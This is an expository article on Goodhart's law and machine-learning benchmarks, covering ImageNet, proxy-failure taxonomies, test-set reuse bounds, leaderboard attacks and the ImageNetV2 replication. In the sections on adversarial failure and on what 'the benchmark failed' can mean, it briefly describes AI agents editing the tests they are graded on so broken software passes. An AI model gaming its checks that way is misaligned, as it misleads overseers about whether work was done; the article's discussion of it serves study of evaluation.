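# Goodhart's law and fixed benchmarks in machine learning, and the testing of robustness, transfer and interactive competence

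## Benchmarks, proxies and Goodhart's law

In machine learning, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. They score an image classifier by the share of photographs it labels correctly. They often score a language model, a program that learns to predict text, by its perplexity, which is the exponential of its average loss per token. Lower perplexity means better prediction. People ultimately want programs that recognise objects wherever the camera points, or that write and reason well, and these scores are proxies, quantities researchers measure in place of those abilities. Goodhart's law, which began as a remark about monetary policy in the 1970s, holds that a measure loses its value as a measure once people make it a target. Machine learning researchers routinely make their measures into targets, so the law is an obvious concern for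 the field.

### How a benchmark works

The builder of a benchmark collects examples with known answers and splits them into a training set and a test set. Developers may use the training set however they like, but the test set is only for scoring. The model with the best test score ranks first. Many benchmarks also have a validation set, which developers use to compare variants of their own models before the final scoring.

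Researchers separate test data from training data because a program can memorise its training examples, and a perfect score on memorised examples is no evidence that it will do well on new ones. *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations*, an essay from Oxford's computer science department, calls this split perhaps the most important rule in the field and says it keeps researchers from fooling themselves. The protection weakens when a developer sees a test score, changes the model and submits it again, because this lets a little information about the test set into the model.

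Developers began optimizing for benchmark scores early. TIMIT, a collection of recorded speech whose first version came out on CD-ROM in December 1988, already had separate training and test portions. According to the textbook *fairness and machine learning* (2021), speech researchers at first objected to formal tests twice a year, but later began to test themselves every hour. Frequent scoring allowed hill climbing, in which developers repeatedly make a small change and keep it if the score rises.

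Funders had wanted such tests to help them decide where to put their money. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes how benchmarks have since become the main way to evaluate models, with a new algorithm judged largely by whether it beats the best previous score. The paper gives MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, as an example of the result. Current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy on it, and researchers consider it too easy to be of much use.

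### ImageNet

ImageNet did more than any other benchmark to establish this pattern. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how it was built. ImageNet's builders took their categories from WordNet, a database that groups English synonyms into concepts, and queried image search engines for each concept in several languages. They then paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to vote on whether each picture showed the concept. By August 2014 the collection held 14,197,122 images under 21,841 concepts.

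The annual ImageNet contest, which began in 2010, used a much smaller part of the dataset, with 1,000 non-overlapping classes, 120 of them dog breeds. From 2012, entrants had 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 validation images. The organisers also released 100,000 test images but withheld the labels and scored submissions on their own server.

Each image carried a single label, which made scoring awkward. A picture with the label "strawberry" might also contain an apple, and a program that answered "apple" would not really be wrong. The organisers therefore let a program name five classes per image and counted a success if any of them matched. The resulting measure is top-5 error. For N test images it is

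error = (1/N) Σᵢ minⱼ dᵢⱼ

where dᵢⱼ is 0 if the program's j-th guess for image i matches the label and 1 if it does not. In words, it is the fraction of images on which all five guesses miss.

The winning top-5 error was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a deep convolutional network, a many-layered model with 60 million parameters that learned its visual features from raw pixels. Its error was 16.4%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which fed hand-designed image features into a linear classifier. With 100,000 test images, a score of this size varies by chance by a little over a tenth of a percentage point, so luck in the choice of images cannot explain a gap of nearly ten points.

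The 2012 result carried such weight in large part because both teams had faced the same hidden labels under the same rule, and the margin was wide. Russakovsky and colleagues call 2012 a turning point. The 2013 contest drew 24 teams, compared with 21 in the previous three years combined, and the vast majority used deep convolutional networks. The winning error fell to 11.7% in 2013 and 6.7% in 2014, on the same test images used in 2012.

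The organisers said the contest's goal was to estimate what photographs contain, for retrieval and automatic annotation. Top-5 error on pictures from Flickr and search engines, labelled with 1,000 classes, is a reasonable proxy for that. It is a weaker proxy for recognising objects in general, and weaker still for "progress in computer vision", which people often take it to measure.

### Goodhart, Strathern and Campbell

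The British economist Charles Goodhart was writing about the Bank of England's troubles after 1971, when the UK authorities adopted a new approach to managing money (Goodhart 1984, *Problems of Monetary Management*). Central banks in this period wanted to control inflation but could not do so directly, so they looked for a measure of the money supply that had moved steadily with national income in the past and set targets for it. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. A bibliography from the Reserve Bank of Australia traces the first reference to the law to a paper Goodhart gave at the bank's Sydney conference that July. Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...".

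*Goodhart's law* (2018), reposted by a central-banking blog, is a first-person account that appears to be Goodhart's own. The economy was in turmoil in 1973 and 1974, so some breakdown was to be expected everywhere, but the writer noticed that it seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. The writer describes the law as a humorous throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. It therefore did not start as a theorem, and it includes no estimate of how large the effect should be.

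The version most people now quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), which dealt with the audit of British universities. Her "ceases" is stronger than Goodhart's "will tend to collapse".

The American psychologist Donald Campbell independently reached a similar conclusion, and Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, places him before Goodhart. Campbell's law states that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator for its decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt the indicator, and the more the indicator distorts the process it is meant to monitor. In one of his cases, schools in Texarkana paid outside contractors according to their pupils' gains on an achievement test, and the contractors taught the answers to items on the final test. This was generally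 thought scandalous, but Campbell noted that people still debated whether contractors should be allowed to tutor pupils on similar items from other tests. Language models raise both issues, as contamination (test questions or answers in the training data) and as test preparation (training on material that resembles the test without containing its questions), and people still argue about test preparation.

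### Four ways a proxy can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms behind the slogan, which itself gives none. In the paper's set-up, a decision-maker cares about a goal G but can see only a proxy M, and accepts whatever has M above some threshold. A Goodhart effect occurs when this optimisation breaks the statistical relationship between M and G.

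Regressional failure is the mildest. Suppose M = G + noise, where the noise is normally distributed. A candidate with a very high M probably has a high G and probably also had lucky noise, so its G is likely to be less impressive than its M. If G is also normal, with variance τ², and the noise has variance σ², then on average only a fraction τ²/(τ² + σ²) of a candidate's lead in M is a lead in G. The same thing happens when we choose the best of many models on a finite test set. Suppose twenty models would each answer 80% of all possible questions correctly, and we score them on 1,000 questions. If their errors are independent, the top model will score about 82.4% on average, and the extra 2.4 points are due to luck.

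Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable with any inexact measure. It is also fairly harmless, because one can allow for it in advance. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone, and suggests simply to "use Bayes". *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply to the original classification, suggests that regressional failure may not be what the law is about, since the law's name implies that something has gone unexpectedly wrong and this is only irreducible error.

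The harm depends on the distribution of the noise, however. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) starts from the same equation and finds that the law is very weak when the noise is normally distributed. But if the noise follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that enormous errors are rare but not negligible, the correlation with G turns negative among the top values of M. Selecting more strongly on the proxy then picks out the largest errors.

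Extremal failure happens when optimisation pushes into a region where the relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant's machine-learning example is a model that fits a simple curve, such as a straight line, to data that bend only slightly over the observed range. The line is a good approximation within that range, but searching for the highest predicted value leads far outside it, where the bend dominates and the prediction is worthless.

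Wrong labels in a benchmark matter more as scores approach the maximum. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 ImageNet test images by hand and found 5 wrong labels, about 0.3%. That hardly matters for a program with 16% error. At 1% error, wrong labels could account for up to a third of the program's apparent mistakes, and a further gain might come from matching the labellers' mistakes.

In causal failure, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but improving the proxy does not improve the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical example involving a reward model, a network that learns to predict how good an answer is and then serves as the target for improving another model. If informative answers tend to be both good and long, the reward model may learn to use length as a sign of quality, and selecting for high predicted quality will then produce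 longer answers that are no better. Manheim and Garrabrant give a classroom example in which a teacher trains general test-taking skill. Scores on two tests that used to be correlated will then probably become less so, because the teacher has altered one of the things that linked them.

Adversarial failure requires another party that knows what the measure is and has its own aims. In the standard example, which may be apocryphal, the British authorities in India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. In machine learning, the other party can be a developer who trains on the test questions to rank higher. It can also be the model, since an agent rewarded for passing software tests may find it easier to change the tests than to fix the software. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* defines the adversarial case as one where the model actively manipulates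 the proxy, and sets it aside on the grounds that the models in its experiments were not powerful enough to do this. That was a judgement about the models of 2022, and the paper warned that its results might break down for more capable ones.

### What "the benchmark failed" can mean

These mechanisms often occur together, and critics of a benchmark seldom say which one is at work. People who say that a benchmark has failed may be making any of three claims about what has gone wrong with the score, and distinguishing these claims helps in interpreting the evidence.

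A benchmark score can overstate how well a model performs even on new data of the same kind. Suppose an image classifier has 90% accuracy on a well-known test set, but only 80% on new photographs collected from the same sources by the same procedure. If the new photographs are no harder than the old ones, ten points of the original score were specific to the original test images. Repeatedly selecting models on the same test set could cause this, as could contamination. Researchers can check for it with a new test set that matches the old one as closely as possible, but the matching is difficult.

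A different complaint is that the score is accurate but does not carry over to other conditions. Suppose the classifier also gets 90% on the new photographs, but 60% on pictures from a security camera at night. Without any cheating or over-tuning, the 90% correctly measured performance on daylight photographs from the web. The error is to read it as a measurement of "object recognition". Detecting this problem requires a deliberate change of conditions, and some argument about which changes are fair, because another fresh sample from the old source would not reveal it.

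The third claim is that the system got its score without doing the task. For example, a coding agent may edit its own tests so that the grader records a success even though the software is still broken. New questions or changed conditions may not reveal this, since the same trick may work on all of them. Someone has to check what the system did or what the grader would accept.

The three claims call for different evidence and repairs. Replacing the test questions every month might fix inflated scores, but it would do nothing about a grader that accepts empty answers. The claims can still overlap. A classifier that identifies cows by the grass behind them is doing something like the task, using a cue that happens to work on the test photographs. This could be described either as a failure to carry over to other photographs or as a way around the task.

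Researchers disagree on how far each claim holds. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) uses a series of real-world cases to argue that overemphasizing metrics causes harm, and proposes ways to limit that harm. Moritz Hardt sets out many of the standard complaints in his book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), but defends benchmarks for the progress they have driven. Part of the disagreement is about the size of the effects, and part arises because people answer one claim with evidence about another. For example, if every model kept its score on a rebuilt test set, that would be good evidence against inflated scores, but it would not show whether a coding agent had tampered with its tests.

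## What theory says about reusing a test set

Statisticians traditionally advise researchers to keep a test set hidden and use it once, but machine learning researchers post theirs online, where they can be reused. An essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems cites a count of more than 15,000 papers with results on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny images in ten classes, and the count excludes the evaluations run while preparing each paper. Such reuse risks adaptive overfitting, where a score is inflated because people chose or tuned their models by repeatedly checking them against the same test set. Theory gives fairly exact limits on this inflation, and the limits depend heavily on whether developers fixed their models before they saw any scores.

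### Models fixed in advance

Suppose a test set has n items drawn at random from a large population, and a model has some true accuracy on that population. Its test score will differ from its true accuracy by luck. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, caps the chance that the difference exceeds ε at 2·exp(−2ε²n). With k models, the chance that at least one of them misses by more than ε is no greater than the sum of the k separate chances, or 2k·exp(−2ε²n). Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, take this bound as their starting point. Setting it equal to a small failure probability δ and solving for ε gives

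ε = √( ln(2k/δ) / 2n )

so that with probability at least 1 − δ, all k scores lie within ε of the truth.

With 50,000 test items (the size of ImageNet's validation set), 500 models and δ = 0.05, ε is about 1.0 percentage point. The number of models appears only inside a logarithm, so 500,000 models would raise ε to about 1.3 points.

The guarantee requires developers to choose all k models without looking at the test set. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) explains that the guarantee no longer covers a model once a team modifies it in response to a score.

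### An analyst who sees the scores

A simple attack shows how much this matters. In a task with two classes, an attacker submits k lists of random labels. Each list will be right on roughly half the items, but rarely on exactly half. With 50,000 items, the average deviation is about 0.18 percentage points. The attacker flips every label in the lists that scored below half, so that all the lists are slightly better than chance on this test set, and then takes a majority vote across the lists for each item.

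The vote adds up the small advantages while the random errors largely cancel. On any one item, the expected number of correct votes exceeds k/2 by k/√(2πn), and the standard deviation of that number is √k/2. Comparing the two gives an apparent gain over chance of about

(1/π)·√(k/n)

or 3.2 points for 500 lists and 50,000 items. The attacker has learned nothing, and the same procedure would score 50% on new items. Only the final vote depends on the scores. The 500 random lists obey the guarantee for fixed models, and one further submission is enough to break it.

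| Submissions (50,000 test items) | Models fixed in advance: all scores within | Voting attack: apparent gain |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.0 points | 3.2 points |
| 5,000 | 1.1 points | 10 points |
| 50,000 | 1.2 points | 29 points |

Blum and Hardt introduced a version of this attack that discards the bad lists instead of flipping them. They simulated it on a leaderboard modelled on those of Kaggle, a company that hosts prediction contests. The public ranking used 4,000 of 12,000 labels. The attacker's public score kept improving with more submissions, while accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed near one half. Kaggle rounded its scores to five decimal places, which was far too fine to prevent the attack, but it protected its final rankings by computing them on labels that the public leaderboard never used.

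### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to give developers less feedback. Their mechanism, the Ladder, records the lowest error so far. If a new submission beats the record by more than a set step η, the Ladder publishes the new error, rounded to a multiple of η. Otherwise it repeats the old record, and the developer learns only that the submission was not a clear improvement.

This works because errors lie between 0 and 1, so the record can fall by η at most about 1/η times. A list of when the record fell, and to what value, contains everything the developer has found out about the test set. There are only so many such lists, and hence only so many models the developer could have submitted in response. We can then apply the bound for fixed models to all of them at once. A larger step shortens the list but makes the published errors coarser. With the best compromise, the gap between the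 published record and the true error of the best model so far is, with high probability, at most of the order of

( ln(kn) / n )^(1/3)

This guarantee is weak for realistic numbers. With 50,000 items and 500 submissions, Blum and Hardt's theorem limits the error only to roughly 9 points, even with a well-chosen step. That is worse than the 3.2-point error that the voting attack causes on an unprotected leaderboard. The guarantee is more useful when there are many more submissions. At a million, the limit is still about 11 points, whereas the voting attack on an ordinary leaderboard would get nearly every test label right. In the simulated attack, the Ladder's bias was also much smaller than its guarantee allows.

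The Ladder algorithm seems to do honest competitors little harm. Blum and Hardt reran a real Kaggle contest, with 1,785 usable submissions from 200 teams, using a variant that sets its own step size, and the top ten barely changed. In *Climbing a shaky ladder*, Hardt (2017) used randomisation to improve the bound on leaderboard error from order n^(−1/3) to n^(−0.4), where n is the size of the test set. But a participant with several accounts can weaken the protection. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) gives a guarantee that requires the test set to grow in proportion to the number of accounts.

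### Why ordinary research is milder than the attack

Few benchmarks use the Ladder, but Blum and Hardt suggested that researchers may imitate it, because those who check only whether a new model scores well above the previous best ignore most of the information that an attacker would exploit.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested something close to this with AI research agents on eight datasets. After each attempt, some agents learned only whether the new model had beaten the best so far. They did at least as well as agents that saw full numerical scores, so the extra detail apparently did little to help honest search. In another experiment, a fresh agent received the training data and a recipe of at most 32 tokens (words or word fragments), but no validation data, and could largely reproduce the first agent's results. A recipe that short can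 hold little information about the quirks of particular validation items.

The result depends on how the agents behave. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score above all else, 38 of 102 checkpoints performed more than 10% better on that data than on held-out data. These gaps disappeared when fresh agents worked from short recipes.

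A more recent result also gives reason to doubt that imitating the Ladder is enough. Language-model benchmarks often report several scores at once, so a submission can be "best" in many ways. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, proved that if the number of criteria is fixed, the test-set size needed for reliable best scores grows only with log k. If the number of criteria grows in proportion to log k, the size needed grows with √k, as it does for an analyst who wants accurate answers about every model.

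Allouah and Duchi also attacked stored results from four language-model benchmarks. Their attacker submitted random rules for sending each question to one of two models, then combined the rules by majority vote. The attacker received feedback only on submissions that no earlier submission had matched or beaten on every task. On average across the benchmarks, it finished first on the reused data but not on held-out data in 95% of trials, compared with 49% when the feedback consisted only of new records in a single combined score. The attacks used 2,048 to 32,768 submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in normal development.

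Models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet classifiers, counting two models as agreeing on an image if both were right or both were wrong. Average agreement was 85%, against the 62% expected from independent mistakes. The bound for k models adds up k chances of a misleading score as if they never overlapped. But if two models fail on nearly the same images, an unlucky draw of images skews both scores, so testing the second adds little new risk.

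Mania and colleagues also showed how loose the simple formula is. With 50,000 items and all scores required to be within one point of the truth, it allows only about 550 fixed models. Using exact binomial probabilities and the models' average accuracy of 75.6%, they got 257,397. Allowing for similarity multiplied this by about four. A stronger assumption, that every model gets a shared set of easy images right and errs independently on the rest, raised it to around 100 million. Real models do not quite satisfy that assumption, because they also share mistakes on the hard images, but this probably makes the estimate too low.

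These counts apply to models fixed in advance. If an analyst chooses models in response to scores, the similarity has to hold across every model the analyst might have tried, which is much harder to check. Similarity also does not protect against the voting attack, because random lists are not similar to one another. There is some evidence, though, that similarity extends beyond image classifiers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantial agreement between language models even on questions that both got wrong, and this agreement was higher among more accurate models.

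Having many classes also makes the attack harder. With m classes, a random label is right only one time in m, and a wrong label no longer reveals the right one. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) proved in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that, in the worst case, an attacker needs at least about m times as many submissions to achieve the same bias, as long as the number of submissions is below roughly n/m.

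ImageNet's 1,000 classes protect it less than they might seem to, because a real attacker does not start from random guesses. A decent classifier can narrow each image down to two likely labels, which brings the problem close to the two-class case. The best attack that Feldman and colleagues found used this trick and gained about 3 points with 5,000 submissions, compared with 10 points in the two-class calculation above. They thought a well-meaning researcher was unlikely to do anything so elaborate by accident.

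### A proxy with error

So far the only error has been luck in the draw of test items, and a larger test set would reduce it. A benchmark can also miss the ability people care about in ways that more items of the same kind would not fix. To cover both, return to the earlier model of regressional failure:

proxy = target + error

If the target and the error are independent and normally distributed, the real share of an observed lead is the target's variance divided by the sum of the two variances. When the target has a standard deviation of 2 and the error a standard deviation of 1, the share is 4/(4 + 1), or 80%, so a model that scores 5 points above average is probably about 4 points better than average. When the error has a standard deviation of 4, the share is 4/(4 + 16), or 20%, and the same model is probably only about 1 point better.

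Sampling luck alone adds only a small error to ImageNet scores. For a classifier with 75% accuracy, the measured accuracy on 50,000 images has a standard deviation of about 0.19 points. If the true accuracies of different models have a standard deviation of 2 points, about 99% of a measured lead is real. If that standard deviation is only 0.2 points, about half of the lead is real, provided the models' errors are independent.

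Independence is a strong assumption. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, worked out the normal case without assuming independence. In the 80% example, a covariance of 1 between target and error lowers the real share to 5/7, or 71%, for the highest scorers. They also showed that whenever the target varies more than the error, the target keeps rising as selection gets stronger, even though the correlation between proxy and target fades among the top scorers, a case they call "benign".

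Selection can stop working altogether if the error has a heavy tail, like the power-law noise mentioned earlier. In one example from *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, the target is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a candidate with a score of 100 must have an error between 99 and 100. If the power law has an exponent of 3.5, an error of 99 is only about 4% more likely than an error of 100, so the score is almost no evidence that the target is near 1 rather than near 0. Under a normal error with a standard deviation of 1, the smaller error would be about 10^43 times more likely, and the target would almost certainly be close to 1. In the power-law case, stricter selection first raises the average target, then lowers it back to what it would be with no selection.

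Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a more general version. As the threshold for the proxy rises without limit, the expected target among the accepted candidates returns to its ordinary average, provided that:

- target and error are independent, and the target has a finite average;
- the error is "subexponential", which roughly means that when two errors have a very large sum, one of them is almost always responsible for it;
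- the target's tail is sufficiently lighter than the error's.

If the error's tail is light enough instead, and the target has no upper limit, the expected target grows without bound.

This result also depends heavily on the error being independent of the target, and Kwa and colleagues say that real cases seem to violate this assumption. In their counterexample, the error is normal and averages zero for candidates with middling target values, and is exactly zero for everyone else. Even without a heavy tail, the highest scores all go to middling candidates, because only their scores can be raised by error. Selecting on the score therefore again yields no gain in the target in the limit.

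It is also unclear how much of this applies to test accuracy, which cannot exceed 100%. A bounded score cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense, though it may behave that way over the range that matters. The theorems are a better fit for unbounded scores, such as those of reward models. Kwa and colleagues examined two public reward models and found their scores mostly consistent with light tails. Yet earlier experiments had found that pushing a reward model's score too high made answers worse. Kwa and colleagues think this was probably because the errors in those experiments depended on the target.

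### The size of the effect

None of these results measures the overfitting in an actual benchmark. The bounds give only the most that could occur, and the voting attack shows what a determined person could do rather than what researchers have done. Some of the evidence is reassuring. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* found little sign of substantial overfitting in over one hundred Kaggle contests, and researchers who rebuilt ImageNet's test set found that newer models mostly kept their lead. But the effects of even common practices remain poorly measured. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) points out that no earlier study had isolated the effect of tuning every model in a comparison on the test set.

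The tail of the error is even harder to measure, because doing so requires knowing the target, and people use a proxy when they cannot observe the target directly. The theory of reuse also does not cover developers who concentrate on the published tasks at the expense of everything else. Truong, Wang and colleagues note in *Strategic Evaluation* that a developer can do this without seeing any test questions. The resulting score may be accurate for new questions of the same kind, so a guarantee against adaptive overfitting would not rule out this practice.

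## Experiments that rebuilt ImageNet and other test sets

A direct way to test whether years of reuse have inflated a benchmark's scores is to run the same models on new data of the same kind. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) did this for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet after almost ten years of intense competition on both. Every model did worse on the new images, but their ranking hardly changed. Researchers still disagree about what caused the drop.

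### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

CIFAR-10 is a cleaned-up subset of Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million pictures, each 32 by 32 pixels, gathered by typing about 75,000 nouns into search engines. The makers of CIFAR-10 had left plenty of suitable pictures unused, so a new test set could come from the same source. For *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues traced every CIFAR-10 image back to its search word and kept the 25 most common words for each class. The search words mattered because they give quite different pictures. The most common one for "airplane" was "stealth_bomber".

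One author then acted as a CIFAR-10 student labeller, following the original instruction sheet to pick about 9,000 candidate images. A second author removed the unclear ones. The team sampled from the rest to match CIFAR-10's mix of search words, removed near-duplicates of CIFAR-10 images, and ran no classifier on the new images until the set was complete. The result, CIFAR-10.1, has about 2,000 images.

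For ImageNet, the team rebuilt the validation set, because most researchers had used it to tune and compare their models. They collected pictures from the photo site Flickr with upload dates similar to those of the originals, and showed them to Mechanical Turk workers in grids of 48. The workers marked the pictures that showed a given class. At least ten workers saw each picture, and the share who marked it is its selection frequency. The grids also contained some original ImageNet images, so the team could estimate selection frequencies for those too. For each class, they then chose ten new images to match the distribution of selection frequencies among the originals. For example, if 40% of the original goldfish pictures had a selection frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new ones came from that range. The resulting set of 10,000 images is ImageNetV2.

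### Lower scores in nearly the same order

Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, top-1 accuracy, which counts only a model's first guess, fell by roughly 11 to 14 points.

| Benchmark | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best model (a PyramidNet) | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 |
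| CIFAR-10 | Random features (not a deep network) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | Best model (PNASNet) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet (the 2012 contest winner) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

The best ImageNet model's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% on the original images to 90% on the new ones, about what the 2013 contest winner scored on the original images. Recht and colleagues estimated that the drop equaled about five years of progress.

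The original score was nonetheless a very good predictor of the new one. Straight lines fitted the results well:

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

The 95% confidence interval for the slope is 1.63 to 1.76 on CIFAR-10 and 1.07 to 1.19 on ImageNet. With a slope of 1.69, two models that were 3 points apart on the old CIFAR-10 images are about 5 points apart on the new ones. Most models that changed rank moved only a few places, among models with almost equal scores. On ImageNet, for instance, PNASNet went from first to third and the fourth-placed model went to first, but both scored 72.2% on the new images, give or take 0.9 points.

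### Three possible sources of the drop

Recht and colleagues split the difference between the old and new scores into three parts. Let S be the original test set and D the population of images it came from, and let S′ and D′ be the new test set and its population. If A is a model's accuracy, then

A(S) − A(S′) = [A(S) − A(D)] + [A(D) − A(D′)] + [A(D′) − A(S′)]

A(S) − A(D) is the adaptivity gap, the amount by which tuning on the original test set has inflated the score. A(D) − A(D′) is the distribution gap, which is positive if the new population is harder. A(D′) − A(S′) is the generalization gap, which comes only from chance in the draw of new images, since nobody had tuned a model on them. With 10,000 images, chance shifts the score by at most about 1 point either way at 95% confidence, or 2 points at 99.99%, which is too little to explain a drop of 11 points.

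Comparing the scores of many models can help separate the adaptivity gap from the distribution gap, which is impossible with one model's scores. Newer models come after more rounds of tuning on the same test set, so they should have larger adaptivity gaps. If much of the progress on ImageNet had been overfitting, newer models would have lost part of their lead on fresh images, and the fitted line would have had a slope below 1. The slopes were above 1, so Recht and colleagues concluded that the distribution gap was the more likely cause of the drop in accuracy.

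Recht and colleagues acknowledged that tuning on the original test set might lower every model's score on the new one by about the same number of points, which would lower the line relating the two scores without changing its slope. Ruling this out would require a second test set, split at random from the original collection and kept hidden for years. Neither benchmark had one, and they recommended that future benchmarks set one aside.

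The slope is also weaker evidence than it seems, because harder images can push it above 1 by themselves. Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of this. Each image has a difficulty, each classifier has a skill s, and the chance of a correct answer is Φ(s − difficulty), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If difficulties are normal with mean μ and variance σ², the classifier's accuracy is

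Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

If the new images are harder by the same amount for every classifier, the quantity inside the brackets falls by the same constant for each. If that constant is 0.45, a classifier with 98.4% accuracy falls to 95.5% and one with 85.6% falls to 73.0%. The actual CIFAR-10 results were 95.5% and 73.1%. A uniform increase in difficulty therefore accounts for nearly all of the 1.69 slope, without assuming that better models were also more robust.

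This is still evidence against adaptive overfitting on CIFAR-10, since overfitting would have put the best models below the predicted curve. On ImageNet, the fitted constant is 0.31 for AlexNet and 0.36 for PNASNet, a difference that corresponds to about 1.5 points of PNASNet's accuracy. A little overfitting among the newer models could explain this difference, but so could a wider spread of difficulty in the new images.

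### Noise in the selection of images

Recht and colleagues also showed that the choice of images strongly affects accuracy. They built two easier ImageNet test sets from the same Flickr pool as ImageNetV2 and checked the labels in all three by hand. ImageNetV2 had an average selection frequency of 0.73, and accuracy on it was 11.8 points lower on average than on the original test set. The second set included only images with a frequency of at least 0.7, which raised the average frequency to 0.85 and reduced the drop to 3.2 points. The third used the ten most frequently selected images in each class. Its average frequency was 0.93, and accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original images. The difference of about 14 points between the hardest and easiest of the three sets is as large as the range of scores among nearly all the convolutional networks in the study that came after AlexNet.

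Since accuracy is so sensitive to selection frequency, a small error in matching the frequencies could cause a large drop. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) argued in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that this happened. About ten workers judged each picture, so the measured frequencies were noisy. Suppose eight out of ten workers select a picture. If it comes from the original ImageNet, which had already been through a quality filter, its true frequency may well be higher than 0.8. If it comes from the unfiltered Flickr pool, where poor pictures are common, it is more likely to be a mediocre picture that an unusually high number of workers happened to select. Matching on measured frequency therefore pairs ImageNet pictures with slightly worse ones from Flickr.

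Engstrom and colleagues compare this to a pile of two-headed coins and a pile of fair coins. If you flip every coin ten times and keep the fair coins that land heads each time, their records match those of the two-headed coins, but they are still fair. This is the regressional failure from the Goodhart literature. Here it affected the construction of the test set rather than the models.

To measure the effect, Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers judge each picture. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, whereas Recht and colleagues had found 71% and 73%. Stricter requirements for workers and better pay may explain why both figures rose, but the workers could not tell which set a picture came from. The bias also showed up in the original data. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with only five of the original judgements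 per picture, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points, as expected if noise were the cause.

They then estimated how large the drop would have been if the frequencies had been properly matched. Reweighting the images by the new measurements reduced it from 11.7 points to 5.7. A standard correction for the remaining noise gave 4.6, and a fuller statistical model gave 3.6, plus or minus 1.5. All three estimates are less than half of the original drop.

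The correction also lowered the slope, from 1.13 ± 0.05 on their set of models to 1.01 ± 0.09. The corrected slope no longer supports the argument that newer models gain more on the new images than on the old. It does not show diminishing returns either, although a slope slightly below 1 is within the margin of error.

Adaptive overfitting could explain some of the remaining 3.6 points, but probably not much. A deliberate attack on ImageNet with 5,000 submissions gained only about 3 points, and ordinary tuning is far less efficient. Engstrom and colleagues suggest other contributors, such as differences between individual workers. Two groups of labellers, years apart, had also approved the original images, while only the later group had approved the new ones.

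Even if noise in the matching caused most of the drop, the models' weakness on these pictures was real. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) trained five people to classify images into all 1,000 classes and had them label both test sets. The people did equally well on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, while every model did worse on ImageNetV2. On the 590 object classes, human accuracy was 4 points above the best model's on ImageNet and 10 points above on ImageNetV2. The pictures that crowd workers selected less often were apparently no harder for careful, trained people.

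### Kaggle contests

Kaggle contests avoid the matching problem because they normally split one test set at random into a public part, used for the running leaderboard, and a private part, used for the final ranking. Both parts come from the same distribution, so any systematic difference between public and private scores is evidence of adaptive overfitting.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* covers 120 of these contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. In 33 of the 34 contests scored by accuracy, public and private scores were nearly equal. The exception had a split that was not properly random. The largest of these contests drew 35,247 submissions without any visible inflation. Overfitting should be worst among the leaders, so the researchers also examined the top 10% of submissions in the four largest contests. In two of the four, public and private scores differed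 by about 1 point, and in one of those two the private scores were higher.

A few contests had larger gaps, mostly where the test data were very limited. One had a public test set of 90 items, and another had about 4,000 items from only seven people. The researchers suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum. They also found more gaps than chance would produce, especially among the top submissions, so some overfitting probably occurred. With hundreds of thousands of test items, however, even a tiny gap is statistically detectable.

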